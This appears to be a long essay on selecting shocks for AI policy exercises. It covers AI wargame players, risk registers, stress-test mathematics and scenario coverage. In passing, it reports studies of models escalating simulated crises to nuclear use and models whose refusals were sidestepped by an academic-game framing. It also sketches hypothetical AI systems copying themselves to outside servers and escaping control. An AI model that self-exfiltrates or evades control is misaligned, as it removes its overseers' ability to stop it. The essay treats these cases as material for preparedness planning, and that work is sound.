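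The same approach would suit the proposed pause in AI development. A designer could take the assumption that no third country can catch up and ask a model for the strongest case against it, with sources and a specific event. The designer could then ask which step in that event is least credible. Fazer also asked its model to make a scenario "more captivating". A designer should leave this until after the selection, because a stated cause makes an event seem more likely, as it did to the forecasters in Istanbul, and a model can add persuasive causes to any event.

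Some evidence suggests that a model's help need not make people think alike. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites research in which assistance from language models improved people's forecasts by 23% without making them less varied. But those people were answering questions someone else had set, whereas a scenario designer has to decide which events to ask about. It is still safer for the team to write its own list before reading the model's, for the same reason that advisers should suggest shocks before they see a draft.

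### Playing the actors

In a game with AI players, the designer gives each model a role, a briefing and sometimes a goal. The model reads what has happened and writes its next move. A person, a set of rules or another model then determines the result.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated military crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases using nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), newer models, including GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model, used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations.

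Payne's game also included a built-in shock. The simulation sometimes escalated further than a player had intended, and the other side could not tell that this was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of matches. The models took the accidents into account, and one reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable and that it could exploit this. This suggests that current models can respond to a shock coherently, but it doesn't show that a government would respond similarly.

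In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear strikes.

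League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' own tendencies. The nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a rival explanation, that models learn from texts full of threats and deterrence theory, with much less about how crises calm down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's players had specified goals and chose from a menu of moves, while players in the first two versions of League and Dawson's game had no set goal and could write any move.

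Both explanations could also be true, since a model might tend to escalate only when it has something to win. Researchers could separate the effects by running four versions with the same models, giving them a menu or free choice, each with and without a goal. They should also give the goal to human players, because anyone told to settle a dispute on their own terms may treat a compromise as failure.

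Small details of a prompt may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presented nine models with one nuclear decision and varied only the language of the prompt. When the researchers asked directly about launching a strike, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine took part once they described the decision as a move in an academic game. An exercise designer might mistake such a refusal for restraint by the country the model is playing.

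Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever be good players in games where people argue over what their actions achieve. Human players hold grudges, forget things and know far less than a model does, and these weaknesses make a game resemble a real crisis. Cohen's view may be too strong, because a designer could restrict what a model knows or remembers. But somebody would have to show that the restricted model then behaves as a tired minister would, and realistic speeches would not be enough evidence of that.

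### Judging what happens

Models can also act as the umpire. The US Army War College (2026) has used them to speed up rulings in student exercises, drawing on a 19th-century form of wargame in which an experienced officer's judgement replaced detailed rules.

*AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) makes the most direct case against relying on such games. Its central objection is that the text models write determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes true in the simulation. Suppose a model playing a foreign intelligence service writes that its agents will persuade three engineers to hand over a model's weights. A second model, acting as umpire, writes that the engineers are worried about their families and agree. The theft succeeds because it was a convincing continuation of the story. Nobody has considered how often engineers would refuse, yet every later move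 depends on the result.

Matlin lists five ways in which these games can fail. One is "decision laundering", in which officials present a choice they had already made as the finding of a simulation. The most relevant to choosing shocks is "failure of strategic imagination", in which the players and the umpire all overlook an option, so it never enters the game. A thousand simulations without a bank run or a strike by data-centre workers could then look like evidence that these events are unlikely, even though no model had proposed them.

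Matlin concludes that no such game should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that outsiders can check. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions.

Human facilitators also invent outcomes, and governments learn from their exercises without demanding a safety case. But players can interrupt a human facilitator and dispute a ruling, while a game played entirely by models may produce hundreds of bad rulings before anyone reads one. It seems right to demand a safety case when officials want to use a game to predict what China would do. A safety case is less necessary when a designer only takes an event from the game and examines its causes and consequences independently.

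Using one model to run the story and another to judge players' moves helps with some errors. *CriticaLLM* (2026) did this in a fantasy role-playing game, where the second model rejected moves that broke the rules or did not fit the situation. The researchers considered Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Every player had at least one move rejected, and most of the rejections were justified. But most players felt that their choices had little effect and that the storytelling model often misunderstood their intentions. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between keeping the plot coherent and letting players change it. In an AI exercise, the same conflict could lead a model to steer an unusual response to a shock back towards the expected story.

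Another safeguard is to determine some results without using the language model. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory that works for the US military, has been connecting language models to AFSIM, an established military simulation. Such software can calculate whether a missile reaches its target. No comparable simulation can determine whether voters would accept a ban on AI, so people would have to judge that themselves or compare several possible outcomes.

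### What speed and repetition can offer

The best argument for AI players is that human games are slow and hard to repeat. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games. League and Dawson point out that human players also have different backgrounds and their moods change from day to day, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one change. With AI players, a designer could run the same game 200 times, then remove cyber power from the ways to win and run it another 200 times.

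Running a game more times gives a more precise estimate of how the models behave. If a model playing China invades Taiwan in 12 of 20 games, the usual margin of error around that 60% is about 21 percentage points. With 1,200 invasions in 2,000 games, it shrinks to about 2 points. But the extra games contain no new information about the Chinese government. Panda and Reddie similarly argue in War on the Rocks that games played by language models provide data on language models.

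That is still useful for testing the exercise. If no AI team responds to an inject, the memo may not make clear that a decision is needed. If every team wins by the same trick, the designer can fix the rule before 30 officials take a day to play it. Models can also give some information on almost every subject, so a small team without a bankruptcy lawyer can get a first idea of who would control a failed company's chips, and then check it with a lawyer.

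In scenarios about advanced AI, some of the actors are AI systems. League and Dawson argue that wargames should include AI wherever officials will use it in real decisions. If a ministry plans to consult a model during a cyberattack, an exercise should include the model's advice, even when it is bad.

### Comparing human and machine lists

The experiments on sameness used metaphors, mottos and other everyday requests, so they don't show whether people would write a more varied list of shocks than models would. Researchers could test this directly by asking teams and models for 30 events that might make one written policy, such as the AI pause, fail. Twenty small teams would work without AI, twenty would write their own lists and then revise them with a model's help, and twenty would start from a model's list. The researchers would also collect twenty lists from each of several models, using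 both a plain request and the best one they could devise.

The teams would have to work in a supervised room because of what Schaeffer and colleagues suspected about their online volunteers. An editor would rewrite all the events in the same plain style to hide who wrote them. Judges would then discard events without a credible chain of causes, sort the rest by cause and consequence, and mark those that would change a decision in the policy.

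The researchers should count the kinds of shock both in each list and across all twenty lists in a group. A model could beat a typical human team on a single list and still do worse overall, because its twenty lists repeat one another while the human teams' lists differ. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, cited by Jiang and colleagues, generative AI similarly increased individual creativity but made the new content less varied as a whole. A designer running one exercise might then reasonably prefer the model's list. A government that wants its departments to prepare for different shocks would do better with the human teams' lists, unless teams that wrote their own lists before consulting a model turned out to keep their variety.

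## Weighing likelihood, severity and usefulness

With dozens of candidate shocks and room for three or four, a designer needs to rank them. Many organisations rank dangers in a *risk register*, a list that scores each event for its likelihood and the harm it would do. The simplest registers multiply the two scores. An event with a 10% chance of happening this year and a cost of £1 billion has an expected cost of £100 million. An event with a 0.01% chance and a cost of £1 trillion has the same expected cost. But a government could pay for the first out of reserves, while the second might ruin it. The estimate for the rarer event is also sensitive to small errors in its likelihood. If the true chance is 0.1%, the expected cost is £1 billion.

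### What the British register leaves out

The UK government keeps a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Officials plot each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000, and that advanced AI poses such risks.

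An older official description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), largely supports this claim but contains an important exception. Officials included a risk if it could credibly occur within two years. In general, they needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.001%) in the next year. (The document also gives the figure as 0.00001%, or one in ten million, which must be an error.) But a deliberate attack could qualify without a probability estimate if credible evidence showed that attackers had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable.

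Foreign spies who want a model's weights could meet the test for attacks. A model that copies itself to rented servers has no human attacker, so officials would probably need evidence of how likely that is. They could also set a risk aside because there was too little evidence to assess it, and that rule probably excluded more AI events than the minimum probability of one in 100,000 did. That minimum is very low, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that some forecasts now put AI risks well above it. But forecasts of something that has never happened are weaker evidence than a century of flood records.

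The two-year limit also had critics. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a UK House of Lords committee, the official in charge of the assessment defended the limit, saying that longer periods bring more uncertainty. But Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute wanted officials to also record a risk's "velocity", meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. Recording velocity would suit AI, because a new model can make an attack practical within months.

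The UK government has since changed its rules. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards and two years ahead for malicious acts. They treat AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy or security, and assess such risks by a separate method. They must also show how chronic risks worsen sudden events, for example when AI speeds up cyberattacks. But an escaped model could itself be an emergency. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis said another department's AI risk register does include loss-of-control scenarios. A designer who takes shocks only from the national register could easily miss them.

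A register can also contain the right event in too mild a form. The Lords committee noted that in 2017 officials gave pandemic flu and new infectious diseases the same high likelihood, four out of five. They expected flu to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but a new disease such as a coronavirus to kill no more than 100. By November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths with COVID-19 as a cause. The officials had judged the likelihood of a new disease well but greatly underestimated its possible severity. An entry for the withdrawal of a widely used AI model would be misleading in the same way if it assumed that hospitals would regain access the next morning.

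### Searching for the worst plausible case

Bank supervisors also have to decide how bad an event to imagine when they run a *stress test*, which checks whether a bank would survive something like a deep recession. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) propose a systematic way to choose that event. They first limit how far a scenario may depart from normal, then search everything within that limit for the scenario with the greatest loss. As they explain in an earlier working paper, a bank that tests only a few standard scenarios may miss a harmful one that is just as plausible.

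In symbols, the method finds the scenario r with the greatest loss, subject to

(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ) ≤ k².

- r is a list of changes in the *risk factors*, the quantities that affect the loss.
- μ (mu) is the list of changes that people expect, so r − μ is how far the scenario departs from expectations.
- Σ (capital sigma) is the *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each factor usually varies and how closely the factors move together.
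- Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. Multiplying by it is like dividing by the usual variation, so a 20% fall counts as a small departure for an erratic factor and a large one for a steady factor.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- k is the limit on how far from normal the scenario may go.

The square root of the left-hand side is the *Mahalanobis distance*. With one factor, it is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

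For example, suppose a national AI programme depends on its computing supply and its funding, and nobody expects either to change. Computing supply has a standard deviation of 10% and funding of 20%. Their correlation is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means they have no tendency to move together and 1 means they move in perfect step. The loss is the sum of the two falls, and k = 2. The table Σ is then

| | Computing | Funding |
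|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10² = 100 | 0.5 × 10 × 20 = 100 |
| Funding | 0.5 × 10 × 20 = 100 | 20² = 400 |

Because the loss is a simple sum, the greatest loss is k times the square root of the total of all four entries:

2 × √700 ≈ 53.

In the worst case, each factor falls in proportion to its row total, which is 200 for computing and 500 for funding, so computing falls by about 15% and funding by about 38%. If the two factors were uncorrelated, the row totals would add up to 500 and the greatest loss would be about 45, from falls of 9% in computing and 36% in funding. Correlation makes the worst case worse because a fall in one factor tends to come with a fall in the other.

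A designer without the formula might cut each factor by two standard deviations, so that computing falls by 20% and funding by 40%. That combination has a distance of 2.3, which is outside the limit. Cutting funding by 40% and leaving computing unchanged also gives 2.3, because computing would normally fall too. Breuer and colleagues show that the most plausible choice is to set any remaining factor to its expected value given the others. Here that is a 10% fall in computing, which reduces the distance to 2.0. Writers of AI scenarios can apply the same idea without mathematics by asking what else would normally change after each shock.

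By keeping k fixed, the method also avoids a problem with earlier versions, which searched a region containing a fixed share of the probability. If the changes follow a bell curve, k = 2 covers about 86% of outcomes with two factors. If eight factors unrelated to the loss are added, k has to rise to about 3.9 to cover the same share. The worst loss then rises from 53 to about 102, although the programme is no more exposed than before.

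In the title of the 2009 article, "useful" means that a scenario suggests ways to reduce the risk. In the example, funding accounts for 38 of the 53 points, so a reserve fund would probably help more than a stockpile of chips. But a single worst case can still leave blind spots. To reduce them, Flood and Korenko, in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, recommend testing a grid of well-spread scenarios.

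### Starting from the failure

*Reverse stress testing* starts with the failure and looks for the most plausible way to reach it. Suppose the AI programme collapses if its falls in computing and funding add up to 60 percentage points. The most plausible route is a 17% fall in computing with a 43% fall in funding, which has a distance of 2.3, compared with 3.5 for a 60% fall in funding alone and 6.9 for a 60% fall in computing alone. A moderate loss of both is much easier to imagine than the complete loss of either, which the programme's managers might have worried about most.

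*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) applies this approach to a bank that would breach its limit on capital, the money it holds to absorb losses. It collects the most plausible breach and scenarios similar to it. This is sensible because nobody should take figures like 17% and 43% literally.

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) shows that when an extreme loss occurs, the risk factors tend to cluster around the likeliest combinations that could produce it. The paper's method for generating scenarios worked in numerical tests on two models of financial networks. For a very rare failure, a designer may therefore need to consider only a few combinations, provided that the model includes the ones that matter.

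People can also reason backwards without numbers. In the proposed pause in AI development, failure might mean that China and the United States both resume training within a year. That could happen because a university team discovers a much cheaper training method, which requires a scientific advance. It could also happen because one government wrongly accuses the other of cheating, which requires only a misread satellite photograph and an angry reaction from a few officials. In a premortem, people would list both causes and as many others as possible, while in a reverse stress test they would look for the cause that needs the least to go wrong.

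### Why AI has no reliable μ or Σ

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* takes the distribution of the risk factors from historical data. A bank has many years of data on interest rates and currency prices. With ten factors, it has to estimate ten expected changes, ten standard deviations and 45 correlations. Advanced AI has been an important industry for only a few years, and no data exist on how investors behave after a powerful model escapes. Many AI shocks are also events that either happen or don't, such as a court banning a product, rather than quantities that move up and down.

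Even estimates of the expected speed of progress are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median answer moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The wording of the question alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. A designer who took μ from the 2022 survey could have got a very different worst case by using the 2023 one.

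Invented numbers can still help test an argument. In the example, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 increases the worst loss from 45 to 59, but the fall in funding stays between 36% and 40%. The advice to protect funding first therefore depends little on the correlation, though it does depend on the guess that funding varies twice as much as computing. Trying different correlations also wouldn't help the designer notice that electricity had been left out.

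### Underwriting imagined disasters

One response to the missing data is to ask people for estimates. Carpenter and colleagues call this process *dark speculation*. They want underwriters to work separately from the people who write the AI catastrophe scenarios, and would give decision-makers a summary of the results.

The simplest version of their model adds up the cost of each catastrophe:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

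Here X(t) is the total loss by time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the cost of one catastrophe. Suppose underwriters expect a stolen model to cause a catastrophe once every 20 years, at an average cost of £4 billion. Over five years, the chance of at least one is about 22%, and the expected loss is 5/20 × £4 billion = £1 billion. An analyst who counts only catastrophes that have already happened would put both figures at zero.

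Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, their process gives better estimates than past events alone. They also expect it to curb excessive fear, because underwriters can assign a low probability to an elaborate but implausible story. This would help limit the inflated estimates Tetlock found when experts worked through scenarios.

The American insurance programme is a much better precedent for estimating cost than for estimating probability, because it asks insurers only for their losses from the Atlanta car bomb, not how likely the bomb is. An insurer can work out those losses from its list of policies, but it has no similar list from which to work out how often an AI system will escape. If two underwriters' estimates of that probability differ by a factor of 100, their average may look precise but be of little use to a decision-maker.

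### Surprise in place of probability

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle thought probability was the wrong tool for some decisions. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* explains Shackle's alternative, in which people rate how surprised they would be, given what they believe now, if an outcome occurred. A score of zero means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the maximum means it seems impossible.

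Probabilities of competing outcomes have to add up to 100%, so anyone who thinks of a new outcome must take probability from the others. Degrees of surprise have no required total. For example, a power grid might fail because of a storm, a cyberattack or a faulty AI system, and an engineer who would not be surprised by any of these would give each a surprise score of zero. If a colleague then suggests a strike, the engineer can give that a zero too without changing the other scores. Surprise scores therefore suit a list of shocks that nobody expects to be complete. They also can't contain the error Tetlock found, in which probabilities added up to 158%.

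Shackle rejected probability mainly because some decisions can be made only once. A *crucial decision* changes the circumstances in which people made it, so they can never face the same choice again. A company that publishes a model's weights, for example, cannot take them back and try the other option. It gets one result, whereas an insurer can average its losses over thousands of house fires. Supporters of probability can reply that people can still hold sensible degrees of belief about unique events, and forecasters do make useful estimates for single elections, but this reply is weaker for events that resemble nothing in the past.

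Shackle also thought that people compare options by their *focus outcomes*, the gain and the loss that most hold their attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. When a company considers publishing its model's weights, the gain might be thousands of small firms building on the model, and the loss might be a criminal using it to shut down hospitals. A designer who asked participants for their focus losses before an exercise would learn what they already fear, and could then choose a different shock.

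Shackle wrote to Jefferson, Shell's chief economist, that his own theory and Shell's scenarios had an "essential unity". But judging scenarios by surprise lets in too much, as did Shell's early rule of accepting anything that logic could not exclude. It can also hide how unlikely a long story is, because a reader who finds no single step surprising may give the whole story a surprise score of zero.

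### Events that lack preparation

In RAND's 2026 advice, Sarma and colleagues want planners to concentrate on cases that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has adequately prepared for. They do not rank events by probability, and they compare their approach with military planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which governments do even if they think a crisis is unlikely. They also argue that preparing for a hard case often produces tools that work in easier ones.

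A severe scenario prepares people for milder versions of the same problem, but perhaps not for a different problem. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain treated pandemic flu as its top risk for years, but its plans didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Similarly, officials who have rehearsed shutting down a rogue model may be no better at keeping hospitals open after a court bans a harmless model that the hospitals rely on.

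RAND's advice also requires a way to tell where preparation is lacking, and Mengesha and colleagues have a procedure for this. For each scenario, they ask whether a government capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate its likely effectiveness and side effects. In a trial with 13 capabilities, they judged that governments would need to prepare 12 in advance. This is only a first indication, because the team intends to rate 65 capabilities and rated each of these 13 at most twice. A designer could ask the same questions about a single shock in an afternoon.

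### Testing the methods on four events

The three approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose a health ministry is considering four events and has collected the following invented judgements.

| Event | Chance per year | Cost | Surprise, from 0 to 10 | Current preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack stops hospital payments for a day | 1 in 10 | £300 million | 1 | A plan that staff have tested |
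| A court orders hospitals to switch off their main AI model | 1 in 50 | £1 billion | 3 | None |
| An AI model copies itself to servers in six countries and disrupts hospitals | Between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5,000 | £10 billion | 4 | Nobody is clearly in charge |
| A meteorite destroys the largest data centre | 1 in 100 million | £10 billion | 9 | The usual plan for outages |

The cyberattack has a higher expected cost (£30 million a year) than the court order (£20 million). But the ministry already has a tested plan for the cyberattack, so rehearsing the court order would probably teach it more. The escaped model could rank first or third, because its expected cost ranges from £2 million to £500 million a year depending on which underwriter is right. We therefore can't use expected cost to decide whether to include it, but it qualifies under RAND's criteria because it is plausible, severe and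 nobody's responsibility.

Lack of preparation is not enough reason to choose an event, since ministries also lack plans for very unlikely events such as contact with aliens. Surprise scores help to remove such events with little effort. But the scores depend on what people currently believe, and the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center would have given commercial spaceflight a high surprise score in 2006. A second group with different experience should therefore score the events too, as Carpenter and colleagues do by keeping underwriters separate from writers.

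Estimates of probability and cost are more useful when the ministry has to decide how to spend money. Suppose a backup system would cost £5 million a year and halve the damage from a court order. If it saved about £10 million a year on average, it would still cover its cost if the court order were half as likely as the underwriters thought. When choosing the shocks themselves, it seems best to discard the nearly impossible events first, then favour those the ministry has not prepared for. No experiment has shown that this order leads to better decisions, so the case for it relies on argument.

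### Shocks that could change a decision

An event can be plausible, severe and unprepared for, and still have no bearing on the sponsor's decision. Suppose the same ministry must choose between buying AI services from one company or paying 15% more to use two. A power cut that disables both companies equally would be a serious emergency, but it would give the ministry no reason to prefer either option. A court ban on one company's model would be a useful test of the choice, because the hospitals could switch to the other company's model if they had a contract with it. One company's bankruptcy would be useful for the same reason.

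A flaw in software that both companies use would test the decision in another way, because the ministry might pay the extra 15% and get no protection. Participants could then decide to buy from two companies only if the companies' systems are independent. Before the exercise, a designer can write down which option looks best after each event. If the same option always looks best, either the decision is easy or the events are badly chosen.

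Sarma and colleagues make a similar point. They say decision-makers often ignore forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help them judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different policies. In the example, the ministry needs to know how many operations hospitals would cancel with one supplier and with two. It learns little from the chance that an AI company will go bankrupt.

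A shock is occasionally useful because it shows that a decision would hold up. If officials expect a bankruptcy to wreck their plan but find that it causes only two days of delay, they may be able to stop paying for an unnecessary safeguard.

### When there is no good response

Some shocks fail because they leave participants with nothing useful to do. In *Confronting Strategic Inertia in a Top Management Team*, Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) describe a scenario exercise they ran for a company's senior managers. The managers had to face several futures that each threatened the company's long-term health. They avoided the decision instead of changing the strategy.

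Hodgkinson and Wright explain this with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. When people see serious risks in every option and have little hope of finding a better one, they tend to put off the decision, pass it to someone else or talk themselves into the current plan. This is one case, and the chief executive's behaviour made the avoidance worse, so the threatening futures may not be the only cause. But exercises on advanced AI clearly carry the same risk, because a scenario can easily end with a machine that nobody can stop.

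An unwinnable shock can still be worth using if an earlier decision would have helped. For example, Mengesha and colleagues found that some scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system called for 12 of the 13 capabilities in the trial, with no substitute for any of the 12. A government that lacked even one could fail, and it could not build the missing ones during the crisis. Officials might lose such an exercise within an hour. The facilitator could then move the scenario back two years, give them enough money for three new capabilities and ask which they would buy. Losing the exercise gives officials a reason to make that decision while they still can.

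Losing in an exercise can also correct false confidence. In 2016, the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, in which ministers, officials, hospitals and prisons practised responding to a severe flu pandemic. According to the UK Parliament report, the exercise showed that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with such extreme demands. This finding was important because other countries thought Britain was very well prepared. But when COVID-19 arrived, the government had not acted on some of the main lessons. One participant blamed a lack of will while ministers were busy with Brexit. An overwhelming shock can reveal a weakness without giving anyone the time, money or authority to fix it, so the sponsor should decide beforehand who will be responsible for acting on the results.

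Finding the point at which a plan breaks is often better than starting far beyond it. A designer could have an AI failure close 10 hospitals, then 50, then 200. If the plan collapses at 50 because only four engineers can restore the system, the ministry knows what to fix. A scenario that closed every hospital at once would make this shortage hard to spot, because the plan would also fail for many other reasons.

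Unwinnable shocks are least suitable for grading participants, who may reasonably conclude that the test was rigged. They can work if participants are graded on how they handle a loss. For example, even when officials cannot restore a failed AI system, an assessor can check whether they moved the sickest patients first and told the public the truth.

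## Choosing a small set that covers different futures

Participants tend to learn the same thing from shocks that score well for the same reason, so the top four candidates in a ranking may not make the best set. A health ministry might rank events by how many weaknesses in its plans they would expose. A cyberattack on hospital payments would expose three: night staff have no authority to disconnect a system, wards keep no paper records, and nobody knows who should talk to the press. A cyberattack on laboratories would expose the same three. The bankruptcy of an AI supplier would expose only one, a contract that doesn't let hospitals keep using the model. Although the bankruptcy ranks last, pairing it with either cyberattack would expose four weaknesses, one more than the two cyberattacks would expose together.

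The value of a shock therefore depends on what else is in the exercise. A good set needs *coverage*, meaning it represents much of the range of possible futures. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) describe two common faults, which are keeping every scenario close to business as usual and mixing cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. They examined the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, and found that a more varied set was possible. In *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) rated six global sets fairly well, but warned that adding scenarios to cover more futures can also add repetition.

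### Three questions and four shocks

With room for only four shocks, a designer can get good coverage by asking a few yes-or-no questions about each candidate. Each question is an *axis* along which shocks can differ. For an exercise about advanced AI, the questions might be:

- Does the trouble first appear outside the AI industry?
- Is it sudden?
- Is its cause unclear?

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, three digits describe any shock, so there are eight possible codes. The following four make a good set.

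| Code | Type of shock | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Inside the industry, gradual, clear cause | Over 18 months, competition leads AI companies to cut safety testing from three months to one week |
| 011 | Inside the industry, sudden, unclear cause | A widely used model starts refusing ordinary requests overnight, and its maker can't tell whether a bug, a saboteur or a change in the model's goals is to blame |
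| 101 | Outside the industry, gradual, unclear cause | Power cuts become more common over a year, and engineers disagree about whether old equipment, hackers or AI control software is causing them |
| 110 | Outside the industry, sudden, clear cause | A large bank fails, and AI companies lose the loans that pay for their data centres |

Any two of these shocks differ on two axes. The set also covers every combination of answers on any two axes. For example, it includes a sudden shock with a clear cause, a sudden one with an unclear cause, a gradual one with a clear cause and a gradual one with an unclear cause.

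The set 000, 001, 010, 011 also includes the cuts in safety testing and the model that refuses requests, but it replaces the power cuts and the bank failure with a model whose answers slowly get worse for no known reason (001) and a theft of model weights that the thieves announce the same day (010). All four shocks start inside the AI industry, so officials could begin their response to each one by calling the same few companies, and they would never have to work with a central bank or an electricity company. The shocks are still reasonable ones, and a panel of AI specialists might well rate them above a bank failure.

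Two shocks, such as 000 and 111, can include every answer once, but then the only shock from outside the industry is also the only sudden one and the only mysterious one. If officials handle it badly, nobody can tell which feature caused the difficulty. The four-shock set separates these features better, though it isn't a controlled experiment, because participants learn and get tired as the day goes on.

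Pairings matter because a plan may cope with each difficulty separately but fail when two occur together. A ministry might have good procedures for emergencies and for investigations, but no way to act within an hour when it doesn't know the cause. The model that refuses requests would expose that gap. The set would miss a weakness that appears only when a shock is sudden, mysterious and from outside the industry. Finding every weakness that depends on a combination of three features would take all eight codes. The other four codes (001, 010, 100 and 111) have the same useful properties as the first four, so a ministry could use them in its next exercise.

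Adding axes requires few extra shocks. Five shocks can include every pairing of answers on any two of four axes, and six can do so for as many as ten axes. But finding a credible event for each code is difficult. A code on ten axes might require a gradual, accidental, reversible shock that begins abroad, harms only companies and has no known cause, and the designer might have to force an event to fit. Leaving out an axis is better than including a shock that participants won't take seriously.

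### Eight crises for each threat

Mengesha and colleagues used this approach to build their library of AI crises, partly to avoid an imbalance like the one they saw in the US National Planning Scenarios. They chose three yes-or-no axes for each of four types of threat, then collected scenarios for the eight combinations of answers.

| Type of threat | Questions that separate its scenarios |
|---|---|
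| Loss of control | Do only a few people or organisations have the AI capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI already begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority to use AI in this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological threats | Does somebody intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority to use AI in this way? Do only a few have the capability? |
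| Cyber threats | Does somebody intend the outcome? Do only a few have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

The questions about intent lead the designer to consider unintended threats as well as attacks. For example, a biological threat could come from an authorised laboratory whose AI system suggests an experiment without identifying it as dangerous. A designer who only listed frightening events would probably think of several terrorist attacks before thinking of this kind of accident.

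Eight combinations for each of four threats would give 32 scenarios. The paper mentions a library of 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations probably have no scenario. To choose between scenarios that fitted the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues used three levels of severity: a national or systemic crisis, a global catastrophe and a threat to humanity's existence. They did not try to choose the most likely scenarios.

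Their pilot gives some idea of how much the scenarios differ. They counted how many of 13 government capabilities, such as cutting off a dangerous model's access to computers, a government would need in each scenario and could not replace. The number ranged from none in a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race" to 12 in some scenarios about loss of control. Scenarios within the same type of threat differed from one another about as much as the types differed from each other.

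Mengesha and colleagues take this as a sign that planners learn more from the axes than from the names of the threats. If they are right, choosing one shock of each type doesn't guarantee good coverage. The responses needed for two loss-of-control scenarios might differ more than those needed for one of them and a cyberattack. For instance, a single company might have the dangerous model and be able to switch it off in one scenario, while thousands of people might have copies in the other.

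They call the numbers illustrative, do not claim that their library or ratings are representative, and expect that another team would have drawn up a different range of scenarios. Some of the variation they found within each type also comes from their selection method, because they chose scenarios that were as different as possible.

The type of threat still affected how often a government would need a capability that it could not improvise in time. The researchers assessed every combination of a capability and a scenario, and found this in 62% of combinations for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. They suggest that existing institutions can already handle part of a biological or cyber crisis. A designer who wants to find gaps in preparation may therefore learn more from loss-of-control scenarios, even if they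 vary a great deal.

The mix of scenarios in a set can also distort the conclusions people draw from it. The pilot ranks a capability by the share of scenarios in which it helps. In a library with twelve cyberattacks and three bank failures, a capability that helps in every cyberattack would seem four times as valuable as one that helps in every bank failure, even if nobody claimed that cyberattacks were four times as likely or important. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that treating all scenarios equally lets the library's mix of scenarios affect the rankings in this way.

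### From a million combinations to five

Real problems often have more than three axes, and each axis can have more than two values. Several methods help people search the resulting combinations. They differ mainly in the inputs they require and the results they produce.

| Method | What people supply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological analysis | Drivers, their possible values, and a judgement of whether each pair of values can occur together | Combinations without serious contradictions |
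| Cross-impact balance | Drivers, their possible values, and scores for how strongly each value encourages or discourages the others | Combinations in which the drivers support one another |
| Scenario discovery | A computer model of the problem, a policy, and many different inputs | Simple descriptions of the conditions in which the policy fails |
| Polyscene | Actors, their aims, permitted events and a limit on the number of events | One chain of events for each outcome that the actors can reach |

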